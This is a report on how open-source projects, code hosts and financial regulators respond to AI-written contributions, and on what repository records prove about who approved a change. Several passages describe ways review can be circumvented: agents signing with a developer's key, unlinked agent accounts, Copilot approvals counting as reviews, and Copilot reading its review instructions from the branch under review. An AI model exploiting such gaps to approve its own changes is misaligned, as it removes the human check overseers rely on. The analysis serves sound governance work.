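Rules against AI-written text can exclude people who don't write English well, which is why Godot's maintainers accept machine translation. Such rules can also exclude disabled contributors, such as someone with dyslexia who relies on software to tidy up their sentences, or someone who can't type for long and dictates rough notes for AI to turn into paragraphs. If the rules are meant to show what contributors understand, they shouldn't penalise people for how they put it into words.

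Many other maintainers make a similar exception. LLVM contributors can use tools to translate or copy-edit their descriptions. Autoware contributors can use machine translation and grammar correction on text they wrote themselves, and don't have to disclose it. SearXNG's maintainers allow translation but ask people to keep the wording as close as possible to the original. The maintainers of Directus, a data management tool, go further and let contributors use AI to help draft their messages, according to Hora and colleagues.

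The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches computing skills, has a policy with a clause on accessibility and inclusion. The clause allows AI to suggest changes to wording and grammar, draft text descriptions of images, and check contributions for dismissive language, if a human meaningfully reviews the result.

The translation exceptions work better for someone who writes fluently in Portuguese than for someone who struggles to write in any language. Autoware's exception, for example, covers text that contributors "wrote" themselves, and it is unclear whether that includes dictated notes reorganised by AI. Directus's rule would clearly allow such notes, but its maintainers then learn less from how well a message explains the change.

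Honest contributors can look suspicious even when they use AI only in permitted ways, because translated or corrected prose often resembles other AI output. The risk is greater in projects whose maintainers judge by appearance. In *Our Policy on AI-Generated Contributions*, Brethorst reserves the right for the Open Transit Software Foundation's maintainers to close any pull request that "looks or feels" AI-generated, and says they won't debate whether it was. A contributor who used a translator would have no way to contest the closure by explaining how the text was written.

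Contributors could help by posting their original text or notes below the AI-polished version. This would take a few seconds, and a reviewer who doubted the English could check whether the explanation was already there before the AI edited it. A contributor could fake the original too, but anyone willing to do that could just as easily fake the English.

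## How do projects enforce the demand, and who bears the cost?

Maintainers mostly enforce their AI rules by closing pull requests they consider careless, which is also the penalty their policies list most often. Since early 2026, some have limited how much an outsider can submit or stopped accepting outside code. These measures save reviewers' time, but they also burden newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

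### What happens to AI slop

The best evidence on enforcement comes from the 1,786 slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected from 76 projects. They searched for titles and labels that maintainers had used to mark slop, and discarded 173 false matches. Contributors opened at most five of these pull requests a month until the summer of 2025, then 13 in September, 62 the following January and 342 in May 2026. The number stayed close to that in June and July, when the data end. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of the phrase "AI slop", but the search also missed pull requests that maintainers described in other words or closed without marking.

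Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786. Another 27 were still open, and the remaining 97.9% had closed unmerged, half of them within about six hours. The high rejection rate partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since maintainers would rarely call a change they wanted "slop". The speed of the closures is more informative because it suggests that maintainers often decide after a quick look, although the study didn't measure review time.

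The flagged pull requests were mostly small, with a median of 37 changed lines in two files, so the size limit that Reddit commenters wanted at Node.js would have stopped few of them. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue.

Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures don't measure disclosure across all AI-assisted contributions, because maintainers had no reason to flag good work whose author was open about using AI, and some flagged contributors may not have used it. But the figures suggest that maintainers can't rely on disclosure to find the contributions that annoy them most.

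The researchers also recorded why maintainers and their bots flagged or closed each pull request. The most common reasons are below, and one pull request could have several.

| Reason | Given by maintainers | Given by bots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| The change made no sense | 122 | – |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 54 |
| The change was pointless | 92 | – |
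| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| The fix didn't work | 64 | – |

Maintainers gave no reason for about a quarter of closures, by Raskin and colleagues' own count, although they write that most closures came without one. Two projects inflate that share. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, supply about 42% of the sample but 339 of the 439 closures without a reason. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason about a tenth of the time.

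### Vouching for newcomers at Ghostty

The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tightened their rules in three steps, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. In August 2025, they began to require disclosure of AI use. In January 2026, they restricted outsiders' use of AI to issues that the project had already accepted. In February, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, added a system that requires a trusted person to vouch for each newcomer. Hashimoto uses AI heavily himself, but he estimated that coding agents had increased bad contributions at least tenfold (mitchellh, 2026).

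Ghostty's contribution rules and Hashimoto's software, Vouch, work together as follows:

1. The newcomer opens a discussion and explains briefly, without AI's help, what they want to change and why.
2. A maintainer who is satisfied replies "!vouch".
3. Vouch adds the newcomer's username to a text file in the project.
4. Whenever someone opens a pull request, Vouch looks for their name in the file and closes the pull request if it isn't there.

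Approved contributors don't have to ask again, but people who contributed to Ghostty before February have to go through the same steps as newcomers. Maintainers can also denounce someone who repeatedly sends poor work, and a bot then closes whatever that person posts. Ghostty's AI policy exempts the maintainers themselves, on the grounds that they have already proved trustworthy.

At Ghostty, a maintainer vouches for someone before seeing any of their code, so the vouch shows only that a short description sounded sensible. The system is still useful because reading a paragraph takes much less time than reviewing a pull request, and because a vouched contributor can later lose access.

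A project can also import other projects' lists of trusted and denounced people, according to the documentation for Vouch (2026), which describes the software as experimental. In *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, the developer rosslazer combined every list he could find on GitHub into a score for each user, giving more weight to popular projects. He hoped that projects would use the scores to approve contributors automatically. But a maintainer who lets someone fix a typo in one program isn't recommending them to every other project, and a mistaken denouncement could do more damage if many projects copied it.

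### Limits on each person

In June, GitHub (2026) introduced a gentler tool that lets maintainers limit how many pull requests each person without write access can have open in a project at once. A contributor who reaches the limit can't open another until one is closed or merged. Drafts don't count towards the limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, administrators have been able to set one limit for all of an organisation's projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

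GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests an agent opens count toward its user's limit. Contributors therefore have to decide which of their agent's changes matter most, which takes at least a little human attention. But someone can still send three changes to each of 200 projects. GitHub's staff acknowledge this gap and are looking for ways to detect people who exploit it.

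Some projects limit how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, allow one, while those of Kilo Code, a coding agent, allow three. Hora and colleagues report that the maintainers of PocketBase, a small database server, for a while accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators.

### What happened at DataFusion

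Apache DataFusion shows how several measures work together. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled. Lamb had always felt that anyone who made the effort to contribute deserved a proper review. When he could no longer keep up, the work became so demotivating that he began to question the future of open-source development.

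After discussing a limit with the community, the maintainers allowed each contributor without write access three open pull requests, not counting drafts. They asked agents not to open any without meaningful human oversight. Lamb also used a script to label unusually prolific authors who were probably putting little effort into each change. If they ignored review comments or answered with an agent's unedited output, he closed their pull requests much sooner than he used to. He had been reluctant, but came to believe these contributors were in effect "stealing my attention", though he thinks most of them mean well.

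Automated tests had become another bottleneck. DataFusion ran them on every pull request using computing capacity shared with other Apache projects, and on some days in the autumn the tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved them to contributors' own copies of the project, which use the contributors' GitHub allowance, and the wait fell to minutes. This is the clearest improvement Lamb reports, and the change didn't require anyone to judge who had used AI.

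He also began checking pull requests that other maintainers had approved and asking for changes before anyone merged them. One contributor's tests and code came to more than 1,200 changed lines at first, but the version DataFusion merged had 191 and showed the new behaviour much more clearly. In another case, different authors kept sending special-case fixes for one kind of database query, and each fix made other queries return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these fixes and began work on a general solution.

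The number of open pull requests was still rising when Lamb described all this on 1 December, and he doesn't expect that to change. It might have risen faster without the new rules, but there is no way to tell from one project. A limit on each account does little when the number of accounts is growing. The flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found came from 1,074 people, and the median person opened just one, which suggests that this problem is common.

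### Closing the door to outside code

Other maintainers have stopped accepting outside code. In February, GitHub (2026) added settings that let maintainers turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, meaning people with write access.

Steve Ruiz, who founded the developer whiteboard tool tldraw, announced in January that his project would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. According to codenote, he had been using an AI command to turn rough ideas into GitHub issues. Outsiders gave these half-formed issues to their own AI tools and sent him plausible but misguided solutions. Ruiz wondered why he should have someone else write the code when that was now the easiest part of the job.

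At Flue, a framework for building agents, a bot closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, compares this to treating contributions as sales leads. Flue's creator, Fred Schott, still wants to hear about problems, but his team would rather have its own agents write the fixes. An engineer at Vercel, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, says his team has learned which of its agents are good at which bugs but knows nothing about the agents that outsiders use. Four weeks after the Vercel team set up its agents, the agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged.

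Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, found the same reasoning at several projects, including OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that now takes outside code by invitation only, and Ladybird, a web browser. They argue that these maintainers aren't rejecting AI-generated code, since they produce plenty of it. Once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to fix it can take less time than reviewing a stranger's fix, so an outsider's description of the problem may be more useful than their code.

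Under this arrangement, evidence that an outsider reviewed and tested a change is largely irrelevant because nobody will look at the change. Users still need somewhere to report problems, but in June GitHub (2026) also let projects restrict issues to collaborators. If a project uses both settings, most of its users can no longer contact it on GitHub unless it keeps its discussion pages open.

### When the host sets the rule

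In July 2026, the members of the association behind Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, voted 358 to 144 to restrict AI-written projects. Codeberg's new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The restriction applies to whole projects, though Raskin and colleagues describe it as a ban on AI-generated contributions. A project with an active community or a long history from before AI coding tools is unlikely to be affected, even if its maintainers accept some AI-written changes.

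Codeberg's reasons are partly financial. A type of storage drive it used to buy for €700 now costs €3,700, and some projects with one developer and almost no users consume more resources than its largest community projects. Its moderators don't plan to scan for AI-written code and will probably tolerate small experiments. But users who send AI contributions to a project that forbids them may no longer be welcome on Codeberg, which gives maintainers' rules some extra force.

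SourceHut (2026), a smaller host, followed with a much stricter rule. Since September, its users may not write new code, bug reports or emails there with AI's help, though they may still privately ask AI to review their work. SourceHut's staff won't use detection tools. They rely on users' honesty, as they do when they let users choose what to pay. If they discover someone has lied, they will suspend the account.

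Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, objects that he couldn't say what percentage of his recent work AI wrote. He also wants a code host to be predictable and reasonably neutral toward the software it hosts. Codeberg's guidelines partly answer the first objection by looking at a project's community and use of resources instead of counting lines. But developers can't be sure in advance how moderators will weigh those factors, which makes the second objection harder to answer.

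### What newcomers pay

The measures differ greatly in how they affect honest newcomers. Suppose a newcomer has one careful fix for a project, while someone else has an agent ready to send 30 unchecked changes.

| Measure | Newcomer with one careful fix | Person with 30 unchecked changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of three open pull requests | Can submit it immediately | Can submit three, then has to wait |
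| Vouching | Has to ask first and wait for a reply | Also has to ask, but can then send all 30 |
| Flags for new accounts | May look suspicious | Can avoid them with an old account |
| No outside code | Can only report the problem | Can only report problems |

The limit is the only one of these measures that places no burden on the newcomer. Judging people by their accounts is the worst of them, because it can penalise the newcomer and miss the other person. A bot at Transformers flags accounts that are new or have copied unusually many projects within a day. An agent's account often fits that description, but the account of a student who joined GitHub this week for a course might fit it too. Transformers' maintainers have also rejected AI-assisted work because it was the author's first contribution, so newcomers there can't use tools that regular contributors can.

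Account history can be useful for relaxing a rule. According to Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, GitHub began letting projects automatically exempt people from the limit on open pull requests on 28 October if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their work. Newcomers can still submit up to the normal limit. Merged work is the better test, since anyone can wait for an account to age.

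Some contributors also face false accusations of using AI. Codeberg's announcement describes this happening to people who put real effort into analysing a problem. Meanwhile, people who do use AI tell their tools to hide the signs. A reviewer in Baltes and colleagues' study complained of comments that smelled like AI when "I just can't prove it", and contributors usually can't prove that they didn't use it.

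Nobody knows how often maintainers wrongly judge contributions to be AI-generated. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors protested in 4.1% of cases. Some said they hadn't used AI, and others lashed out. The researchers take the low figure as some reassurance that maintainers were mostly right, but it is weak evidence because a newcomer who gets a curt rejection within hours may leave without protesting, especially if the only reason given is that the change looked like AI.

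GitHub now lets maintainers archive a pull request, which hides it from everyone except the project's administrators, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Maintainers can use this to hide spam without deleting the record. But it could also make mistakes harder to notice, because contributors whose work is archived by mistake can no longer show it to anyone who might take their side.

### Fewer future maintainers?

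Many maintainers began by sending a small fix to a project they used. Robles and German warn that a project that refuses such fixes may eventually have nobody to take over from its maintainers. Agents can hide the problem for years, because one maintainer with good tools can keep a project looking busy while remaining the only person who understands it.

Newcomers can still join by invitation, but existing members decide whom to invite. Robles and German point out that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, so the next generation of maintainers may resemble the current one. Users also lose a way to get features that the maintainers don't care about. They could once improve a feature's chances by writing it themselves, but now they can only ask for it.

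Robles and German predict these effects but don't measure any of them. The projects that have closed to outside code are also poor evidence for the rest of open source, because a volunteer project that closes can't hire maintainers the way OpenAI can for Codex. Afroz and colleagues found signs of strain in mentoring programmes, which volunteers depend on for recruits. One mentor's organisation had stopped assigning issues to newcomers, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years.

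Robles and German want projects to train future maintainers deliberately. They don't recommend reopening pull requests to everyone, because that would bring back the workload that led maintainers to close them. Chiang suggests one way to do the training: outsiders could review other people's changes and write tests that reproduce bugs, and projects could give them credit for it. That would let newcomers learn the code while taking work off the maintainers, though a newcomer could hand the review to an AI agent too.

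### What maintainers gain

Maintainers who use GitHub's limits report relief. Nicholas Tindle, who works on AutoGPT, an AI agent, says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again", because he knows a contributor hasn't opened five or ten careless ones. Even before AI made the problem worse, Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had struggled with enthusiastic users who sent many near-identical changes. He says the limit lets the project keep taking outside contributions at a pace its maintainers can manage.

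GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, so they probably aren't typical, but they are plausible. Tindle's also matters for newcomers. If maintainers have given up on the queue, being free to submit doesn't help anyone waiting for a review. A limit that makes maintainers willing to look again may give a careful newcomer a better chance than having no restrictions.

Baltes and colleagues recommend that projects measure review time, rework and bugs in merged code before and after they adopt new rules. None of the projects described here has published such a comparison. DataFusion clearly shortened its wait for tests, but the shorter wait doesn't show how much time reviewers saved.

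### Trusted people can do harm too

In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. The attacker had contributed useful work for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers before releasing the malicious versions. By then, the account would have passed a test based on its age or merged changes, and the other maintainer would surely have vouched for the attacker.

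Chiang uses this case to argue that limits on outsiders address the volume of contributions but not whether maintainers can trust the people who send them. The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through JavaScript packages, also came from accounts that other developers already trusted. Chiang worries that projects will mistake the new limits for security measures.

One of Chiang's examples, Jazzband, is less convincing. The group, whose members jointly maintained 84 Python projects, announced in March that it would shut down because of the flood of AI-generated spam. Anyone could join, and its more than 3,000 members shared access to its code, so deciding whom to admit was a matter of security. At Ghostty, by contrast, a vouch only allows someone to propose changes, and a maintainer still has to approve them.

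The xz attack could have got past even careful reviewers. The attacker hid harmful code in files that looked like test data, and put the instructions that activated it only in the packages released to users. A reviewer who read every change in the public repository would not have seen those instructions.

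## What can repository records prove about who approved a change?

Contributors write their own sign-offs, labels and explanations, so readers have to decide whether to believe them. GitHub and similar sites also record what people do there, and these records are much harder to fake. They show which account or key was used for an action, and usually when. But coding agents can use accounts and keys too, so a record that appears to show two people agreeing may involve only one person.

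### What each record proves

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author and committer names in a commit | What someone's settings contained when they made the commit | Whether the people named had anything to do with it |
| Signed commit | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this content | Whether the holder wrote it, read it or is a person |
| Rule requiring an approval | While the rule was on, accounts without an exemption couldn't merge without an approval | Whether it was on at the time, and whether an exempt account merged the change |
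| Approval | A particular account approved the change at a particular time | Whether anyone read it, and whether the project merged that version |
| Merge log | A particular account merged the change at a particular time | Whether that person agreed with the change or just pressed the button |
| Signed attestation | The signer made a statement that nobody has altered since | Whether the statement was true |

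Each Git commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the history. According to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, users can set both names on their own computers, so the names alone are weak evidence of who made a commit.

A cryptographic signature is much better evidence. The developer signs with a private key, which only they should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. GitHub marks a commit that passes this check as "Verified".

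GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes the limits of the "Verified" badge. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, so the signature shows only that the person was logged in. If the author and the committer are different people, the signature doesn't show that the author consented. GitHub also checks each signature once and keeps the result, even if the developer later revokes the key. A former employee's old commits therefore stay "Verified", but so does anything a thief signed with a stolen key before its owner noticed. If a maintainer uses "Rebase and merge", GitHub adds new, unsigned copies of the commits to the main branch.

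The badge doesn't show that a person made the commit either. Copilot now signs every commit it makes, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026). Before this change, projects that required signed commits kept Copilot out entirely, perhaps by accident. An agent on a developer's own computer may be able to sign with the developer's key, which would give its commits the same signature as the developer's own.

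Required approvals depend on the settings of a protected branch, which is usually the project's main line of code. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals from accounts with write access, or an approval from whoever owns the affected code. But GitHub's *About protected branches* describes several defaults and options that matter to anyone who reads the record later:

- The rules don't apply to administrators unless someone turns on a setting that includes them.
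- An approval can outlast the code it was for. Administrators can have GitHub cancel approvals when the code changes, or require someone other than the last person to change it to approve the latest version, but both settings are optional.
- If a reviewer asks for changes and then isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection.
- A required test doesn't have to pass, because GitHub also accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral".

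Someone checking a particular change should look for an approval of its final version from an account that doesn't belong to the change's author, because knowing that the project requires approvals isn't enough.

### SLSA's four source levels

A company that uses an open-source library can't easily find out what settings the project had in place when it merged each change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard meant to give such users evidence they can check. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), introduced a Source Track covering how people write, review and manage source code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each adding to the one before.

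| Level | What it requires | What a user still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system such as Git | Whether the history is complete |
| 2 | The project preserves its history, and the hosting system attests who made each change, when, and which rules it enforced | Whether those rules included review |
| 3 | The hosting system enforces the organisation's own rules on the branches it chooses to protect | Whether two people had to agree |
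| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | How carefully they looked |

Each organisation chooses its own rules at level 3, so a project could apparently reach that level by requiring tests but no review.

An organisation that claims to enforce a rule must show that it has done so continuously. If administrators turn off required approvals, merge an urgent fix, and then turn approvals back on, the organisation's claim restarts with the first new version after approvals are restored. Someone who checks only the project's current settings won't see the gap.

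Level 4 also closes some of the gaps in GitHub's optional settings. The two people must agree to the final version, so any code the author adds during the review needs review too. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, and the hosting system must clearly show reviewers what would change. Level 4 recommends, but doesn't require, that reviewers at least consider security.

The two people can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Both must be "trusted persons", whom SLSA defines as humans with the organisation's permission to propose and approve changes. An outside contributor may be allowed to review changes but not to approve them. If an outside contributor submits a fix, two maintainers have to review it, because the contributor isn't a trusted person. That would add a lot of work for a project like DataFusion, which already has hundreds of pull requests waiting.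 A project with only one maintainer can't reach level 4.

SLSA defines a "trusted robot" as automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined purposes, and whose identity and code no single person can influence. The organisation may permanently exempt a robot from a rule, for example by letting it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates the outside libraries a project uses. However, a robot never counts as one of the two people required for a review.

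Coding agents don't fit this category well because they do whatever someone asks, whereas Dependabot does the same narrow job every time. If an organisation exempted its agent from review on the grounds that no employee can alter the agent's code, any employee who could give the agent instructions could still change the software alone, which is the risk that level 4 is supposed to reduce.

The hosting system gives users a signed summary of the level that each version of the code has reached. Under SLSA, each hosting system chooses the format of the more detailed evidence, including any attestation of a code review, so users may have to interpret different records from different hosts. The rules for the summary list levels 0 to 3 as allowed values but omit level 4, presumably by mistake.

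The Source Track also does not cover what happens to the code after review. Even at level 4, a project could release a package that differs from its reviewed source, as happened with xz.

### One developer, one agent, one approval

Suppose Marek, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix a bug in his company's billing system. The agent opens a pull request, and Marek reads and approves it. Has one person agreed to the change, or have two?

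Only one person has reviewed the change. Two-person review is meant partly to stop one person from changing the software alone, and here Marek both ordered the change and accepted it. Someone could argue that the agent was the author and Marek the independent reviewer, and he may well notice mistakes that he would have missed in his own code. But if he misunderstood the bug when he wrote the prompt, he will probably approve a fix based on the same misunderstanding.

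When Copilot runs as an agent on GitHub's servers, the record shows fairly clearly who did what. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of each commit and Marek, who gave it the task, as the co-author. Some projects tell contributors to delete co-author lines that do the reverse and name the tool as the human's helper. Only people with write access can give Copilot a task, so the project already trusts the co-author with its code. Marek's approval doesn't count toward the required number, and a colleague, Dana, has to approve the change.

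It is less clear whether Marek and Dana would satisfy SLSA. They do if Marek counts as the person who submitted the change. If Copilot counts as the submitter, two people have to review the result. Marek could presumably be one of them, but only if he examined the finished code, which GitHub doesn't require. Treating Copilot as the submitter is stricter and seems better, since a person can ask for a change without looking at what the agent produced.

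Dana might also want something changed. If she edits the code herself and then approves it, she has approved her own work, which the optional rule about the last person to change the code would prevent. If she instead asks Copilot to make the edits, GitHub would list her as co-author of the new commits, but the rule it describes disqualifies only the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. Her approval would presumably still count, even though Copilot wrote part of the change at her request and Marek may not have seen that part.

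GitHub can apply its rule because it runs Copilot and records who gave Copilot the task. If Marek's agent runs on his own computer, the pull request normally comes from his account, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But if the agent has a separate account that GitHub can't connect to Marek, the record shows two accounts but not that one person controlled both. A company that uses such accounts needs its own list of who is responsible for each.

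In *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a complaint on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user had set up one automation to write small changes and another to approve the low-risk ones. The second couldn't approve the first one's work because both had the same identity. This block stopped changes that no person would have looked at, but it only checked whether the accounts matched, not whether a person was involved.

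### When Copilot approves

In a 2025 essay, GitHub described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is "willing to own it". Its guide to the risks of the Copilot agent also lists human review and merging among the safeguards. But since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count toward required approvals, and in repositories that allow this, the approval rule no longer guarantees that a second person was involved. The feature is still in preview, and GitHub's description of it doesn't exclude pull requests by Copilot's own agent.

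An approval from Copilot shows that an automated review took place and found the change ready to merge. GitHub says this review usually takes less than 30 seconds and advises adding a human review. Copilot skips files that list a project's outside libraries, such as package.json in JavaScript projects, even though a new library can bring in far more code than the rest of the change. Copilot also takes its review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but it also lets whoever wrote the change influence the review, which makes Copilot less independent than a colleague.

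The record names Copilot as the approver, so a careful reader can tell its approval from a human's, but a count of approvals alone doesn't show the difference. Under SLSA, Copilot's approval wouldn't count toward the two people required, because a trusted person must be human. A project can therefore satisfy GitHub's approval rule on every change and still not reach level 4.

Agents take part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*. By default, Copilot only leaves comments, so that figure doesn't measure how often its approval replaces a person's.

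### Links to session logs

Contributors can edit a session log before they post it, but GitHub stores its own agent's logs. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced in March that each Copilot commit would include an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer, a permanent link to the session that produced the commit.

If Marek used Copilot on GitHub's servers, Dana could follow this link to see what he asked for, which tools Copilot used and which tests it ran. An auditor could do the same months later. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that anyone with access to the repository can see these sessions by default, and that users can archive but not delete them.

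By contrast, sessions on a developer's own computer are private by default, even when the developer uses Copilot, and users can delete them. Marek could therefore decide whether Dana or the auditor ever saw how he had made the change. A company that wants logs as evidence has a reason to make its developers run their agents on GitHub's servers, though some will probably find that less convenient.

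### Which lines did AI write?

A single commit often contains both a person's work and an agent's. Agent Trace, a format that the company behind Cursor proposed in January 2026, is meant to record the difference line by line. Under Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a record lists the files involved and the ranges of lines that came from each conversation with an agent. It marks each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation. Someone who wondered about a particular line could look it up in three steps:

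1. Use Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed the line.
2. Find the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line, and follow its link to the conversation.

A project could then count AI-written lines instead of asking contributors whether AI wrote a "substantial" part. The record would still not show whether those lines were the difficult ones.

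Cursor's minimal example of a valid record contains only a version number, an identifier, a time, and the claim that AI wrote lines 1–50 of one file. It doesn't name a model, a conversation or a commit. The format has no approval field, so a record can't show who accepted the lines. It also has no signature field, so a reader can't tell from the record whether someone has altered it. Cursor left copyright and training data out of the format's scope, so a record wouldn't show whether the AI had copied the code from somebody else's project.

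Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, supports the proposal. It argues that Git stores only the differences between lines because developers in 2005 emailed patches and had to keep them small. It also argues that developers now lack context, and that putting every prompt into code comments would bury the code. con/serve's *Git AI* also lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules as backers.

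There is less evidence that people use the format. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and rated the format "Assess", the consultancy's label for technologies worth exploring. Cursor invited comments on the specification, which is an early draft, version 0.1.0. Cursor hasn't settled how to handle commits that developers combine or rewrite, and the version number in the specification's examples doesn't match the required pattern.

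Git AI, an open-source extension to Git that is now part of OpenAI, records authorship by line. After every edit, each supported agent reports the lines it has written. When the developer commits, Git AI attaches this information to the commit as a git note, which leaves the commit unchanged. The note lists the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the session.

Git AI identifies AI-written code from the agents' reports rather than the code's style, which avoids the false accusations that some contributors face. But it counts whatever the developer edits between those reports as human-written, so code pasted from a chatbot in a browser would presumably count as the developer's own.

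The notes are also easy to change. When a developer reorganises a project's history, Git creates new commits that the old notes no longer match. Git AI rewrites the notes automatically in most such cases, although its developers list a few exceptions. This keeps the information useful, but a note that software routinely rewrites is weaker evidence than a signed commit.

### Where to keep the prompts

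Session logs can be long and can contain secrets, so where a tool stores them matters. Agent Trace leaves that decision to each tool, and existing tools store their logs in different places.

Since version 1.0, Git AI has kept sessions outside the repository, either on the developer's computer or on a server the team controls. This keeps the repository small, prevents secrets from leaking into it, and lets the team decide who can read each session. But it also splits the evidence between two places. Someone who copies the project gets the notes on who wrote each line, but may be unable to open the linked sessions. Even the short notes can cause trouble in a large company, because hundreds of developers may try to update them at once. Git AI's developers recommend that such companies move the notes to its hosted service.

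Entire, another tool, stores the transcripts in the repository. It adds a trailer to the commit identifying the stored session, and the developer's next push sends the transcript to the server unless they have turned this off. This keeps the evidence with the code, but anyone who can read the repository can also read the transcripts, including the general public if the project is public.

The software tries to remove passwords and keys first, but Entire tells users to treat this as "a safety net rather than a guarantee". Short passwords can get through. Images go through unchanged, so a screenshot of a customer's account would reach the server. The filter for personal data is off by default. A developer can also delete the trailer before committing, which leaves the commit with no link to its transcript.

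Scarlett (2026), writing for Entire, suggests that projects with public code can keep session data in a separate private repository. That would protect contributors' privacy and still let maintainers check how a change came about. But a company that uses the project's code couldn't read the transcripts, so it would have no more evidence than before.

A signature could at least show that a transcript hasn't changed since it was signed. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages, tool use and reasoning. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The format is meant to work with different suppliers' agents, so an auditor wouldn't need a separate method for each one. The auditor would still have to trust whoever ran the agent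 to have recorded the whole session before signing it.

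## What do financial regulators and auditors ask for?

Banks had to record who approved software changes long before AI could write code, and financial supervisors have mostly applied those rules to AI-written code. Binding EU rules require the approval of a change to be separate from requesting and making it, whether a person or AI wrote the code. The German and Australian supervisors have discussed AI-written code directly, but only in guidance.

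### Independent approval under EU law

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies in the EU. Article 17 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774*, a legally binding supplement to DORA, sets out the detailed rules on software changes. For every software change, firms must have "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. According to the regulation's introduction, this independence is meant to keep the evaluation of changes objective and avoid conflicts of interest.

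This requirement may be stricter than ordinary two-person review. If the developers on a team approve each other's work, two people have agreed to each change, but the same team both makes and approves it. Article 17 doesn't define "functions" and leaves the choice of mechanism to the firm, so it is unclear whether a teammate is independent enough.

Article 17 does not explicitly require the approver to be human either. Its drafters presumably had departments and their staff in mind. A firm that relied on Copilot's approval alone would have to persuade its supervisor that an AI reviewer is an independent function, which would be especially hard if Copilot had also written the code.

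Firms must also check that each change meets their security requirements, document its purpose and expected outcome, test it in a controlled way, and have a plan for reversing it. They may follow a separate procedure in an emergency, but they must document, reassess and approve the change afterwards. A bank whose agent repairs faults overnight might be able to use the emergency procedure, although if approval waited until morning, the repair would already have been running for hours.

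Article 16 requires "source code reviews" that cover both static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Software can do much of this testing, so a firm's record of a source code review doesn't necessarily mean that a person read the code.

The same article requires firms to analyse and test open-source code, where feasible, before they use it in their live systems. This gives a bank some evidence of its own about a library, regardless of what the library's maintainers checked.

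Under Articles 20 and 21, each member of staff must have a unique account, and firms must make sure that users are "identifiable for the actions performed". Firms must also be able to identify the systems that access their information. An agent with its own account would satisfy that requirement, but the account wouldn't identify the person who told the agent what to do. According to the regulation's introduction, if several people share an account, the firm should still be able to hold someone accountable for what happens through it. An agent that takes instructions from a team is much like a shared account, so firms would be wise to record who gave each instruction.

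Some smaller firms follow a simplified version of these rules. Article 38, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, still requires them to have a procedure for recording and testing all changes to their systems.

### BaFin: the same rules for people and machines

In December 2025, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, explained how DORA applies to AI. According to its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), the same rules apply in principle to all code, "sei es durch Menschen oder Maschinen" (whether by people or machines). A German bank therefore needs the same approvals for a change whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

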